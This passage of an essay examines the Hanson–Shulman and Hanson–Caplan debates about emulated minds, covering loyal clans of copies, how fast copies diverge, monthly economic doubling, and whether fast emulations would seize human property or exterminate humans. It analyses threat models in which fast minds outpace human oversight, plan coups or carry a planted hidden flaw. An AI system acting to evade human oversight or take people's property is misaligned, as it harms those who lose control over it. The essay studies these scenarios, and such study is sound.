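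A clan would also struggle to enforce a promise that a member could keep only by dying. Suppose its members agree not to work for less than $8,000 a year, and one of them runs out of money. She can honour the agreement and lose her hardware, or take a job at $6,000 and survive. Threatening to delete her won't help, because she already faces deletion if she keeps the agreement. A member who cared more about the clan than about herself would keep it without any threat.

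### Shulman's argument for superorganisms

Shulman notes that altruism among relatives, multicellular bodies and insect colonies all depend on the benefits of cooperation, and that larger benefits mean stronger selection for cooperation. He argues that the benefits would be extremely large for emulations that accept deletion.

Short-lived copies would get more work out of the same hardware, but Shulman sees this as roughly a one-time gain. He thinks repeated rounds of trial and error on thousands of copies could matter more. If each round raised productivity by 5%, 17 rounds would exceed the 2.2-fold gain from replacing a 12-hour worker with one-hour copies, and 50 rounds would raise productivity more than 11-fold.

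Copies also make unusually good experimental subjects. Suppose a new teaching method raises test scores by 1 point, while the scores of different people have a standard deviation of 15 points. Researchers would need about 3,500 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If the scores of copies from one snapshot had a standard deviation of only 3 points, about 140 in each group would be enough.

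Results from one clan might not apply to anyone else. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of notes on a world of biological clones, includes the joke that scientists there "can cure cancer in Mikes". Shulman counts this limit as an advantage for superorganisms, because rivals can't copy a method that works only on one clan.

The same techniques could produce reliable loyalty. Operators could give copies of a saved mind psychological tests, place them in staged situations and inspect their software as it ran. Later copies of that mind would start with the loyalties the operators had tested. Experience might change those loyalties, so members would agree to end after a limited time and let fresh copies replace them.

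Loyal members of a superorganism could also protect the clan's investment in research by not making extra copies of themselves, so the clan would not need courts to restrain them. If an improved emulation copied itself freely, wages would fall to subsistence and the clan would recover little of what it had spent. Patents might help, but emulated labour would make up so much of a firm's costs that firms would be enormously tempted to pirate it.

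Shulman doesn't think it matters why members accept deletion. Some may regard it as forgetting, while others may regard it as death and accept it anyway. A soldier willing to die for her country, for example, might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects.

Rising rents then drive out those who refuse. Suppose a self-concerned emulation does $5,500 worth of work a year on a machine that rents for $5,000, while a superorganism gets $7,000 worth of work from the same machine. The superorganism can profitably keep renting more machines even as its demand pushes the rent above $5,500. The self-concerned emulation then can't pay the rent unless she has savings or other income.

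A country could ban superorganisms, but Shulman expects it to fall behind countries that allow them. If its economy doubled every two months and a rival's economy, starting at the same size, doubled every month, the rival's would be 64 times as large after a year. The first country might then drop its ban to catch up, or the rival might disarm it.

### A war that only one side can bear

To show how differently superorganisms would behave, Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one made up of superorganisms and the other of self-concerned individuals. Either power could destroy the other completely by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants.

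Striking first would be a disaster for the self-concerned individuals, because each would face a 90% chance of death. It would be no worse for the superorganisms than the deletion and replacement they go through every day, and they could use the resources they captured to build new hardware and fill it with copies. If their numbers doubled every month, they would recover in a little over three months.

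The example shows why threatening to kill people might not deter a superorganism. But retaliation would also destroy machines, factories and perhaps the saved minds. Hanson points out that emulations would fear the destruction of war even if they did not fear death. A superorganism that had just lost 90% of its hardware would be easy for a third power to attack. Self-concerned emulations might also be bolder than Shulman assumes if they kept snapshots somewhere safe and regarded being restored from them as survival.

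### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in October 2011 with a post called *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agreed that shared values make coordination easier, but thought Shulman had overestimated the benefits and underestimated the drawbacks.

He began with evolution and human organisations, where successful systems often enforce shared values and loyalty on a small scale but much less on a large one. The values within one brain fit together better than those within a family or species, and a firm is more united than a nation. This is a reason to doubt that large groups of copies would stay united, but it is weaker evidence about copies because no nation has ever been able to replace its citizens with duplicates whose loyalty it had tested.

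Hanson also argued that people can share all their values and still coordinate badly. Two copies of the lawyer may both want to meet a filing deadline but miss it because each assumes the other has sent the papers. A commenter on the post added that the content of the values matters too. If every copy believes that the individual comes first, they will still fight over the last machine despite sharing that belief. Members of a superorganism must put the group first, but they can disagree about almost everything else.

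Hanson thought Shulman pictured a mind's values as a small file that engineers could cheaply install in every part of a larger system. He doubted that values can be separated so cleanly from the rest of a mind. Copies that adapt to different work may change their values along with their skills, and finding and correcting those changes could be expensive.

Using brief copies of one central mind would keep values uniform, but Hanson thought it would greatly reduce innovation. The best all-round copy may also be much worse at each job than a specialist. Suppose a tax specialist handles 100 tax cases a month, a merger specialist handles 100 mergers, and a generalist handles 80 of either. A superorganism of generalists would then produce a fifth less than one made up of specialists. It could use a separate template for each specialty, but the templates would adapt to different work and might diverge.

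He also objects that genetic and cultural evolution have already made people good at belonging to loyal teams, so increasing loyalty further would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility. This objection is less convincing because human teammates have different genes and partly competing interests, which may limit their loyalty even if more loyalty would not impair their thinking.

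Finally, Hanson argued that property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the same benefits more easily. Farmers whose land produced too little have long faced starvation, which rewarded efficient farming without requiring devotion to a group. An emulation could agree before being copied that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for hardware. Clans would need property law anyway to stop outsiders from stealing or enslaving their members, and applying it inside the clan as well would take little extra effort.

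Contracts are a good substitute for loyalty when someone can enforce them. For example, a hardware owner can switch off a copy that agreed to end, even if it no longer agrees. Contracts are much less useful in war, in politics or against secret piracy, where there may be no court to enforce them. Shulman's paper mentions piracy and political action as examples, and Hanson's reply is weakest on such cases.

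In a note added to the post, Hanson conceded part of the argument. He expected each range of jobs to have an efficient scale of training, at which all the workers are copies of one intensively trained emulation. These workers would find it easier to share values, so they could coordinate somewhat better, but he saw no particular reason for this to produce much more coordination on larger scales.

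### How quickly copies would grow apart

The two men therefore disagree mainly about how large a loyal group can become. This depends mostly on how fast copies of one mind diverge and how much it costs to prevent that. A clan whose copies stayed alike for decades could fill a thousand different professions with members who trusted each other completely, but if their loyalties diverged within weeks, the clan would have to keep replacing them.

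The closest human comparison to copies is identical twins, who share their genes and usually their home. *Maternal expressions of warmth and negativity and adolescent mental health*, a twin study, compared their mental health symptoms at age 12. The correlation within pairs was 0.28 for depression and 0.69 for both ADHD and conduct disorder, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means twins are no more alike than strangers. The study attributes between a third and three quarters of the variation in its mental health measures to individual experience and measurement error.

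Values can differ just as much. *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency* measured people's concern for the next generation and found a correlation of 0.28 between identical twins and 0.20 between fraternal twins.

If the correlation is r, the typical difference between identical twins is √(1 − r) times the typical difference between two unrelated people. Twins therefore differ 85% as much as unrelated people at a correlation of 0.28, and 56% as much at 0.69.

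These figures exaggerate the real differences. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* explains that twin researchers use "unique environment" for everything that makes identical twins differ, including errors in the questionnaire. If 30% of the variation in scores were error, the measured correlation of 0.28 would imply a true correlation of 0.40, and twins would differ 77% as much as strangers.

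Giving copies similar surroundings might not keep them alike either. *Missing compared to what?*, a review of twin research, quotes a large analysis of personality that found "no trace" of a shared environment making twins more alike. But the study of concern for the next generation found signs of such an effect.

Identical twins show that the same genes can produce people with different values, but they are a poor guide to how fast copies would diverge. Twins have had separate brains since before birth, while copies of an adult start with the same memories and settled opinions. Adults may also change slowly. According to *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits*, political attitudes are much more stable than researchers often suggest.

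To estimate roughly how fast copies diverge, suppose experience pushes each copy's values in random directions, so that the typical difference between two copies grows with the square root of time. Suppose also, as a pessimistic guess, that after 40 subjective years apart they differ as much as strangers.

| Subjective time since copying | Difference, as a share of that between strangers | Calendar time at 1,000 times human speed |
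|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.2% | 3.6 seconds |
| 1 week | 2% | 10 minutes |
| 1 year | 16% | 9 hours |
| 10 years | 50% | 3.7 days |
| 40 years | 100% | 15 days |

On these assumptions, a clan that replaced its members every subjective week would see little drift. Many of the differences would be harmless, since a change in musical taste, for example, need not make a copy less loyal. But the model leaves out sudden changes in loyalty, which might occur if a copy discovered that its clan had lied to it.

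### What it costs to keep copies alike

Replacing a member with a fresh copy discards her experience. Suppose a worker's output rises each year by 5% of its starting level over a ten-year career. Her average output is 125% of the starting level. If the clan resets her every year, the average is only 102.5%, a loss of 18%. Weekly resets raise the loss to 20%. In the earlier example of slavery, employing one overseer for every ten workers added 10% to hardware costs, so letting workers drift and supervising them could be cheaper than resetting them.

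A large clan can avoid much of this loss by using an experienced copy as the next template, as the plumber did. Suppose it tests ten veterans for a month each year and copies the best one. If the clan has 10,000 members in the same job, testing takes ten months of hardware time for every 120,000 months of work, or less than 0.01%. If only ten members do the job, testing adds about 8%. The method works best when members face similar problems, because one veteran will then have learned most of what the others have.

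Updating the template keeps members similar to one another, but they can still drift away from the founder. Each new template has another year of experience, and tests may miss a small change in its aims. If a clan's tax lawyers and surgeons update their templates separately, each branch could stay united while the two grow apart.

Divergence therefore supports Hanson's view of the ordinary economy, where loyal groups would probably be about as large as a common trade. Shulman's argument is stronger for soldiers and police officers. A government might accept a 20% loss in their output to be sure of their loyalty, and it could standardise much of their work. The tests would have to be very good, though, because any undetected weakness would be present in every copy.

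### Merging copies instead of replacing them

The clan could have both experience and uniformity if it could combine what its members had learned. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) considers connecting two brains so that each can use the knowledge stored in the other. The paper compares this to reversing a split-brain operation, in which surgeons cut the connection between the two halves of the brain, leaving two separate streams of attention.

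Between 200 and 250 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the brain. Sotala and Valpola estimate that merging two people's minds would take at least millions of connections, but the implant they cite had 96 electrodes. With emulations, engineers could add the connections in software, but the standard scenario assumes that they can't yet make such merged minds work.

Even with enough connections, each brain would have to learn what the other's signals meant. Sotala and Valpola expect this to take at least days, and more likely months or years, for a biological brain joined to an artificial extension. Copies of one person might learn faster because their brains started out the same. But if merging took three months after every year of work, it would use a fifth of the clan's hardware time, about as much as the clan would lose through resets.

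Merging could also solve the problem of free-riding, in which members of a group do less than they could and hope others will make up for it. Two minds that became one would have the same goals, and neither could later betray the other. But people may agree only roughly about what they want. Sotala and Valpola imagine two communists who merge and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Copies of one person would start with more in common, but those who had spent years in different jobs might also discover such differences.

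Sotala and Valpola leave open whether memories and skills can move between minds without bringing values and goals along. If they can, a clan could keep one loyal template and add what thousands of copies had learned. Otherwise, every merger would also bring in any changes in the copies' aims. A rival could exploit this by creating a mind with a hidden flaw and sending it to join the clan.

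## Biological humans beside a faster economy

An economy run by clans of emulations would have little work for biological humans. Caplan complained on Econlib that *The Age of Em* hardly describes their lives, which he thought most readers would care about more than anything else in the book. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that very little would happen to them in an era lasting a year or two. But by his own account they would lose their wages, become much richer as a group, and live beside minds that experience thousands of years in that time. Their wealth and the time they had to react would depend on how fast the economy grew.

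### Where the one-month doubling time comes from

Because factories could make emulated workers as fast as they make other equipment, the whole economy could grow about as fast as its factories could copy themselves. Hanson doesn't attribute this growth to faster thinking. On his book's website, he calls it a myth that fast minds would greatly speed up growth.

In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson describes a 3D printer that can make about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half also took three days, the printer could copy itself in about a week. If the other half took ten times as long, copying the printer would take about five weeks. Slate Star Codex quotes a similar estimate for ordinary industry, in which factories and machine shops need one to three months to produce machines equivalent to their own. Hanson expects innovation to shorten these times.

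Hanson also extrapolates from history. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimates that the hunting economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 900 years and the industrial economy every 15 years. Growth therefore became about 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. He writes that another jump of this size would shorten the doubling time to between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60, however, gives longer doubling times of about three weeks and three months.

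The historical method has produced very different answers. Hanson (1998), in a mailing-list message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gave a range of one month to four years for the doubling time. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, suggested a doubling time measured in days. Both estimates depend on a few transitions and on rough guesses about the distant past. In a discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a contributor who had built a statistical model of long-run growth conceded that the data might be too poor for elaborate mathematics to help much.

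Hanson calls the historical pattern a weak clue. For the rest of the book, he uses a doubling time of one month, which is within the printer's range and at the fast end of the range for factories.

### Would bottlenecks slow it down?

Caplan considers this the craziest claim in the book. A printer that can copy itself still needs raw materials, electricity and a building, and someone has to approve the building. On Econlib, he lists zoning, other regulations, natural resources and good locations among the obstacles. If emulations were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at their usual pace.

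In a second Econlib post, he added that faster growth runs into more obstacles, so an economy that doubled every month would have to keep overcoming them faster and faster. Even if emulations existed, he thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance of monthly doubling, and he predicted that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree with him.

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that people could have used the same argument to rule out the jumps to farming and industry. Obstacles may have delayed those eras, but people eventually overcame them. He agreed that an emulation economy would have to eliminate many of today's delays, and thought a city or nation might do so because it could then quickly dominate the world. This answers the objection about zoning better than the one about slow construction, since a power station takes time to build even if a government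 waives the permits.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) tests the physical part of the dispute with data on 398 industries in the United States. It calculates how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it produced, used today's production methods, and replaced all its workers with robots and computers. Its estimates, which allow for harder mining, a switch away from fossil fuels, and construction delays, are that the economy would double in about 1.2 years with factories staffed around the clock, or in about nine months if no machine ever stopped. With one plausible level of consumption, these doubling times rise to 2.2 and 1.2 years.

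These figures raise problems for both Caplan and Hanson. Caplan later wrote on Econlib that the economy would never double in a year, but the physical limits in this model allow almost that. However, the model leaves out zoning and politics, and it assumes an economy with far more heavy industry than today's, which would take several years to build. Hanson's one-month doubling time would require growth about 14 times as fast as the 1.2-year estimate. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats as the best current practice. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 46-fold in the time it took to build such a factory. Hanson expects emulations to use modular buildings that go up quickly and don't last as long as ours.

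Better technology might close some of the gap. *The Industrial Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, also estimates that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with current technology, but suggests that microscopic machines might eventually do so in days or weeks. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* points out that some complex organisms reproduce in days, so a few months might be a conservative estimate of how long a machine economy would take to copy itself. Nobody has yet built machines that can copy themselves this quickly.

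The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* is more sceptical because research productivity has been falling sharply. This weakens Hanson's forecast less than forecasts that rely on an explosion of new ideas, since he expects emulation economies to grow mainly by adding workers and equipment. But if today's methods allow the economy to double at best roughly once a year, his forecast of monthly doubling still requires a great deal of innovation.

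Even sympathetic economists usually discuss much slower growth than Hanson does. A report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, uses "explosive growth" to mean an economy that doubles every two or three years. Hanson's economy would double 24 to 36 times as often. The report argues that growth has accelerated before, so 120 years of steady growth can't rule out another acceleration.

Some of Caplan's readers asked who would buy all this output. Hanson replied in the comments on the Econlib review that workers in a subsistence economy mostly produce what they need to exist, which for emulations means computers, energy, cooling and buildings. An economy 4,000 times larger would therefore not contain 4,000 times as much food or housing for humans.

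### Living on assets

An economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 (2^12) times as large after a year. An investment that earned the average return would grow just as much, turning $10,000 into about $41 million. Hanson said in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that all humans would have to retire, but as a group they would be rich and quickly get richer.

Slower growth would still make retirement much cheaper than it is now. The table assumes savings earn a return equal to the economy's growth rate and food and housing prices stay the same.

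| Time for the economy to double | $10,000 after one year | Savings needed to provide $30,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | $10,500 | $634,000 |
| 2.2 years | $13,700 | $81,000 |
| 1.2 years | $17,800 | $38,000 |
| 1 month | $41 million | $2,500 |

In the last row, the retiree has $2,500 that doubles every month, so she can withdraw $2,500 a month without reducing her savings. But if she does, her savings never grow, while the economy becomes 4,096 times larger in a year. Even an investor who withdrew nothing would fall behind if she earned 50% a month instead of 100%. She would become 130 times richer in that year but lose about 97% of her share of total wealth.

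A smaller share matters most for things that growth can't make more plentiful, such as land in a good location. Hanson expects extremely high rents to keep most humans out of emulation cities.

Few people would earn exactly the average return. Shares in an office block for human workers might become nearly worthless, while land suitable for an emulation city might be worth a fortune. Delays would also be expensive. If an heir had to leave her inheritance in cash for three months while a court settled the estate, it would not grow, while people who had been fully invested would on average have eight times as much as before.

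### Owning only labour

Most working people's largest asset is their future pay. Suppose a 30-year-old teacher has $20,000 in savings and expects to earn $1.5 million over her career. Nearly 99% of this total is future pay, which could disappear if wages fell to the cost of running an emulated mind.

In 1994 Hanson advised people to diversify into assets such as mutual funds and real estate, and to consider selling fractions of their future wages. The teacher might get $50,000 today by promising an investor 5% of her earnings for life. If she invested the money and the economy doubled every 1.2 years, she would earn about $39,000 a year in returns. The investor would lose most of his $50,000, but could afford the loss if he also owned businesses that benefited from emulations.

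She would need to sell her future wages before emulations looked imminent, because after that nobody would pay much for them. The contract would also slightly reduce her reason to work, and few investors offer one today. Hanson recognised that such markets would have to develop and that some people wouldn't use them. He also advised people to save more.

In the MIT IDE interview, he suggested insurance as an alternative. An insurer that promised to support people who lost their wages would face claims from almost every customer at once. It could pay them only if it had invested its reserves in assets that gained value when emulations arrived.

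Hanson's case for accepting emulations is that total wealth would rise enough to make almost everyone better off. That increase would not help someone with no savings, insurance or generous relatives unless a government redistributed some of the gains.

There might be little time to arrange this. Hanson wrote for IEEE Spectrum that if the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would begin to double annually within three years of the first noticeable change. It might then grow a million-fold, or about 20 doublings, in two more years. In the interview, he therefore recommended preparing before clear signs appear. He also suggested that parents consider teaching their children to be willing to emigrate to the new civilisation.

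### A thousand years of politics in one

Hanson considers 1,000 times human speed typical for emulations. At that speed, an emulation would experience six weeks during a one-hour parliamentary hearing and 82 years during a 30-day public consultation.

Humans would have much less time to adapt. In a summary of his chapter on humans, Hanson expects their world to look mostly as it did before emulations, with most large changes during the era coming from outside, through wars, new products, and changes in wages, interest rates and land rents. In his IEEE Spectrum article, he expects organisations to put fast minds in positions of authority and leave slow human committees and regulators behind.

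Humans would fall furthest behind in overseeing things that happen inside computers, such as negotiations, software and political plots. Buildings and power stations would still take calendar time to build. If a human official spent a month considering a permit for a power station, emulations would experience 83 years, but the economy would only double. The official could still keep some control by deciding who got land and electricity, as long as emulations couldn't get them from a more permissive government.

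Caplan thinks humans would remain in charge because they would own most of the wealth. In his Econlib rejoinder, he compares them to General Motors shareholders, who don't need to assemble cars themselves. Hanson answered a similar point under the original review by asking how much control shareholders really have over public companies. If managers ran at 1,000 times human speed, an annual shareholder meeting would take place once every 1,000 years of their subjective time. Emulated trustees could watch the managers for human owners, but the owners would have the same problem trusting them as they would with fast overseers.

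Humans might also lose influence in elections. Hanson thinks giving each emulation one vote would work badly, but that votes weighted by speed might be feasible. One vote each would give clans a reason to make more copies before an election. But if votes were proportional to speed, one emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would have as many votes as 1,000 biological humans.

### The comparison with retirees

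Hanson hopes that emulations would treat humans much as workers today treat retired people. Workers don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because this would threaten the laws and financial systems that workers also rely on, and partly because they know and care about many retirees. In 1994 Hanson used the same argument to explain why short people don't kill tall people. Short people have tall friends, and if the killers got away with it, blond people might be next.

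This argument depends on close contact between the groups. Hanson noted that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and recommended letting emulations live, work and trade with ordinary humans as fully as possible. But such contact would be difficult in the future he forecasts. Emulations would crowd into a few dense cities while humans lived elsewhere, and a two-minute conversation with a human would take an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed about 33 subjective hours.

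The comparison with today's retirees also leaves out workers' own interest in protecting old people. Most workers expect to become old, but emulations wouldn't expect to become biological humans. Caplan argued on Econlib that emulations would develop a separate identity within a few of their own generations, while humans contributed nothing to the economy and still owned most of it. Skenazy (2016) reports in *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?* that Caplan suggested gratitude might protect humans for the first five generations. If generations were 25 to 30 years apart, that would be 125 to 150 subjective years, or less than two calendar months at 1,000 times human speed.

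Shared financial institutions could protect biological humans for longer than the gratitude of emulations would. If humans and emulations owned shares in the same investment funds, seizing a fund would hurt both. Emulations could still pass a law that confiscated only the shares of biological humans. Some emulations might oppose the law because it could set a precedent for taking property from unpopular clans, but they would worry less if everyone believed the rule would never apply to emulations.

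Confiscating human property might also be more tempting if humans owned 90% of the world's wealth than if they owned 0.1%, since so small a gain might not justify undermining confidence in property. Humans who fell behind as investors could therefore become safer from theft even as they lost political influence.

### Caplan's 40%

The 40% annual risk that Caplan calculated assumes that every generation of emulations has the same 0.5% chance of taking human property, whatever happened before. The total risk over n generations is

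1 − 0.995^n

This risk reaches 40% in a calendar year only if the year contains about 100 generations. At 1,000 times human speed, with generations 25 to 30 years apart, a year would contain 33 to 40 generations, and the risk would be 15% to 18%. Caplan said that emulations would experience "millennia" in a human year. Fitting 100 generations of 30 years into a year would require running at 3,000 times human speed.

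| Speed-up | Subjective years between generations | Generations per calendar year | Risk in one year | Risk in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 33 | 15% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 40 | 18% | 33% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 100 | 39% | 63% |

Human generations may also be the wrong unit. Hanson told MIT IDE that emulations who kept working beyond short tasks might have useful careers of about a century in subjective time. If replacing the people in charge took that long, a calendar year would contain only ten generations, and the risk would fall to about 5%.

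The other problem is that successive generations might not face independent risks. Whether emulations respect human property could depend mostly on who volunteered for scanning and which laws they inherited. Suppose these early choices have a 10% chance of producing a hostile society, in which each generation has a 5% chance of seizing human wealth, and otherwise there is no risk. The first generation's overall risk is still 0.5%, but the total risk over 40 generations is only 8.7%. It can never exceed 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the society is not hostile.

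Caplan expects the risk to increase as emulations and humans grow apart. If it started at 0.5% and rose by 0.05 percentage points with each generation, the cumulative risk after 40 generations would be about 45%. The 0.5% is only Caplan's illustration, so the calculation can't establish how dangerous emulations would be, but it shows that a risk humans would ignore for a generation could become serious within a year. However, a long period of peace might make property rights more secure, as more institutions came to depend on them.

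Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would happen after the era of emulations. The two men returned to the subject on 17 October 2016, when they debated at The Soho Forum (2016) whether robots would eventually dominate the world and eliminate humans' ability to earn wages. Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson had given a 30% chance that emulations would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant to say at most 30%, but wasn't sure what he had said.

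If a year contained 40 generations with equal and independent risks, a 30% annual risk would mean about 0.9% per generation, which is higher than Caplan's illustrative figure. But Hanson's 30% was an upper limit on the risk of extermination, while Caplan's calculation concerned the loss of property. Skenazy reports that equal numbers of audience members switched to each side during the debate.

### Allies who run slowly

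Emulations that were no longer competitive at work could reduce their speed and live on their investments, which would put them in a similar position to humans with savings. Slate Star Codex suggests that these retirees would have much the same interests as humans, and might gain political influence like that of AARP, the American lobby for older people.

The speed that an emulation can afford from interest alone is

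speed = savings × annual interest rate ÷ annual cost at human speed

In the earlier example, an emulation with $10 in savings could run at a thousandth of human speed. In a fast-growing economy, the same savings would support a much higher speed. Suppose running an emulation at human speed costs $5,000 a year, and savings double every month. A retiree could then run at human speed indefinitely on savings of about $417, the price of one month of hardware. A worker running at 1,000 times human speed would earn at least that much in one subjective month, or about 44 minutes of calendar time. If savings doubled every 1.2 years instead, the retiree would need about $6,400, or 15 subjective months of the worker's pay.

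There could be many such retirees. At 1,000 times human speed, a career of one subjective century lasts about 37 calendar days. If the number of emulations with long careers doubled every month and all of them retired, about 44% of those ever created would be retired at any time. They would be a powerful voting bloc if each emulation had one vote. But if votes were weighted by speed and the retirees ran at human speed, they would have less than 0.1% of the vote.

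Retired emulations would have a strong interest in protecting savings and avoiding war, but they would be as slow as humans to notice danger. If fast emulations spent six subjective weeks planning a coup, their retired relatives would have about an hour to discover it.

Retirees could pay a faster advocate to represent them. Running one at 1,000 times human speed would cost about $5 million a year in hardware, which 10,000 retirees could cover by contributing $500 each. Biological humans could join the same fund. If an advocate's useful career lasted a subjective century, the fund would go through about ten advocates a year, and its members would have little time to judge whether each one was still loyal to them.

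## Would competition preserve or erode human values

Retired emulations and biological humans would both depend on what later emulations cared about, and competition might change that. Suppose the emulated lawyer works twelve hours a day and plays the piano for one, while an equally skilled rival works all thirteen. Each runs on a machine that costs $5,000 a year. If hourly pay has fallen until the rival earns just enough to cover that cost, the lawyer earns about $4,615. Unless playing the piano makes her at least 8% more productive in her working hours, she must find another $385 a year or stop playing.

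The fear is that choices like this, repeated across a whole population, would remove most of what people value. The argument for this *value erosion* has five premises:

1. **Copies inherit values.** The lawyer's copies will love the piano, and the rival's copies won't.
2. **Numbers follow resources.** Minds that earn more than they cost get copied more.
3. **Some valued activities cost more than they earn.** The piano is one of them if it doesn't improve her legal work enough.
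4. **Nobody can stop the process.** Clans or countries that protect such activities fall behind those that don't.
5. **The process has time to finish.**

If all five are true, the costly activities shrink to almost nothing, even if nearly everyone alive at the start wanted to keep them. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this kind of outcome an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than foragers did, so their numbers grew and they won most fights over territory. Foragers had to move, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were worse fed and sicker than foragers. But farmers still sang, joked and raised families, so the example is stronger evidence that competition can worsen lives than that it can destroy values.

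Assadi gives two reasons why people's apparent freedom to ignore competition today may not last. Incomes could eventually return to the Malthusian level. Technology also now changes so quickly that selection has little time to produce the institutions best suited to it, but this limit would disappear if technology stopped changing.

Nick Bostrom made the best-known case that competition could erode human values, though he did not predict that it would. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) challenges the comfortable belief that evolution, having produced minds and culture, will go on producing good things. Bostrom argued that past progress is weak evidence for this belief. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, every observer would live on one of the rest and see a long history of success.

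### Minds that outsource and minds that only work

Bostrom described two futures in which intelligence and wealth keep growing while everything worth having disappears. In one, engineers learn to connect parts of one emulated mind to parts of others. An emulation that needs arithmetic only for its accounts can rent an arithmetic module, then a language module to express its thoughts, and finally an executive module to examine its goals and run its life. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, which gives everyone a reason to standardise. Some emulations keep doing things for themselves, much as some people today knit their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and lose out over time.

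This process might end in a world with structures far more intricate than a human brain, none of which is conscious. Bostrom called such a society "uninhabited" in a sense. He objected to it because nobody would be left to benefit from its wealth, not because machines would have replaced biological people. He thought a mind on silicon could matter just as much as one made of neurons.

This future needs technology that the standard emulation scenario excludes, because Hanson assumes that engineers can't yet take minds apart. It also requires mixed modules to work better than whole minds. Bostrom considered the possibility that a mathematics module must be shaped to fit a particular language module, and both to fit a particular executive module, in which case minds of roughly human size might remain the most efficient arrangement. He saw no good reason to be confident of this, because human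 minds may be the best design only for brains that can't copy their parts or exchange large amounts of data.

In Bostrom's other future, minds are still conscious but no longer have humour, love, games, art, sport, friendship or conversation. People enjoy these things because the tastes for them helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce. In the future, the best-paid activity might be nonstop repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. These pleasures could disappear without anyone taking minds apart, since employers could select workers who don't miss leisure and make small adjustments to the rest.

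In his Slate Star Codex review, Scott Alexander suggests what those adjustments might be. Hanson expects some emulations to suppress their sexuality because it takes time and attention. Alexander points out that a high enough dose of an existing antidepressant can already suppress it. He is more worried about stimulants, which help people concentrate but can damage their health and cause addiction. An emulation has no body to damage, and an operator could apply a stimulant's effect to one small region of its brain and restore a snapshot if something went wrong. An employer who found his lawyer thinking about philosophy could raise the dose instead of replacing her.

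### Agents who spend and agents who multiply

Bostrom called agents *eudaemonic*, from the Greek for flourishing, if they remain conscious and spend some of their resources on activities they value for their own sake. They compete with *fitness-maximising* agents, who use everything they have to multiply. Most people today are not fitness maximisers. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but few men do. Bostrom concluded that human desires are out of balance with present conditions, and that evolution or technology could remove the imbalance.

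He also distinguished two ways eudaemonic agents could lose. They might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive indefinitely with a falling share of the world's wealth. The second would happen to an investor whose savings grow by 50% a month while the economy doubles every month.

Bostrom considered even this second outcome a disaster, because the maximisers would use up matter, space and sunlight that could have supported better lives. That judgement is right only if the eudaemonic agents could otherwise have had those resources. He acknowledged that some agents without feelings, such as robots that own property, might produce so much that everyone else ended up with more.

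Secure property would therefore protect a good deal. The lawyer could pay for her hour at the piano indefinitely with about $7,700 invested at 5%, whatever her rivals did. Bostrom gave three reasons why a free market might still fail to protect people like her:

- More productive maximisers might take eudaemonic agents' property, either by force or by getting governments to pass laws in their own favour.
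- Eudaemonic agents, or their copies, might gradually come to prefer growth. Error-correcting codes can keep copies accurate, but they can't stop a mind from changing as it learns, and they are no help if the first population already includes maximisers.
- A million people might all want music-loving minds to exist in the distant future, while each sees that her own contribution would make no difference and spends her money on something else.

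A small group that protected music at its own expense would face the same competition from other groups, which is why Bostrom thought only a singleton could permanently prevent the erosion of human values.

### An economy that serves no one

Alexander takes the idea further, following his own reading of the philosopher Nick Land. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes that technology helps people, its workers support families, and its chief executive wants a large yacht. A mother drives her child to football practice in one of the cars. The company seeks profit, but that profit serves purposes outside the economy.

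Now robots replace the workers, a design algorithm replaces the inventor, and business software replaces the chief executive. Each change raises profits. Banks that lend only in order to grow replace the shareholders, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other factories. If every company does the same, automated banks finance automated firms that sell to one another. The economy can still build railways, fight wars and colonise planets, but no one benefits. Alexander regards Hanson's emulation economy as an early stage of this process, in which people remain but have lost some of what made them human.

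Some of these steps are more likely than others. A company gains by replacing an expensive worker, but it doesn't obviously gain by replacing its owners, who can collect and spend the profits of a fully automated firm. The owners disappear only if institutions that never spend on consumption outgrow those that do, or take the owners' property. Alexander's economy is therefore an extreme case of Bostrom's fitness maximisers, in which firms do the maximising. It differs from an emulation economy that mostly builds hardware for emulations, because that hardware keeps somebody alive.

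### What competition might keep

The strongest objection to the view that competition erodes human values is that competition produced them. Hanson replied to Alexander on Overcoming Bias that human behaviours and mental abilities exist because they helped our ancestors compete. Employers looking for productive minds would therefore do better to repair those abilities and find new uses for them than to discard most of them. Love and sex, for example, help people form and keep relationships that are often useful at work.

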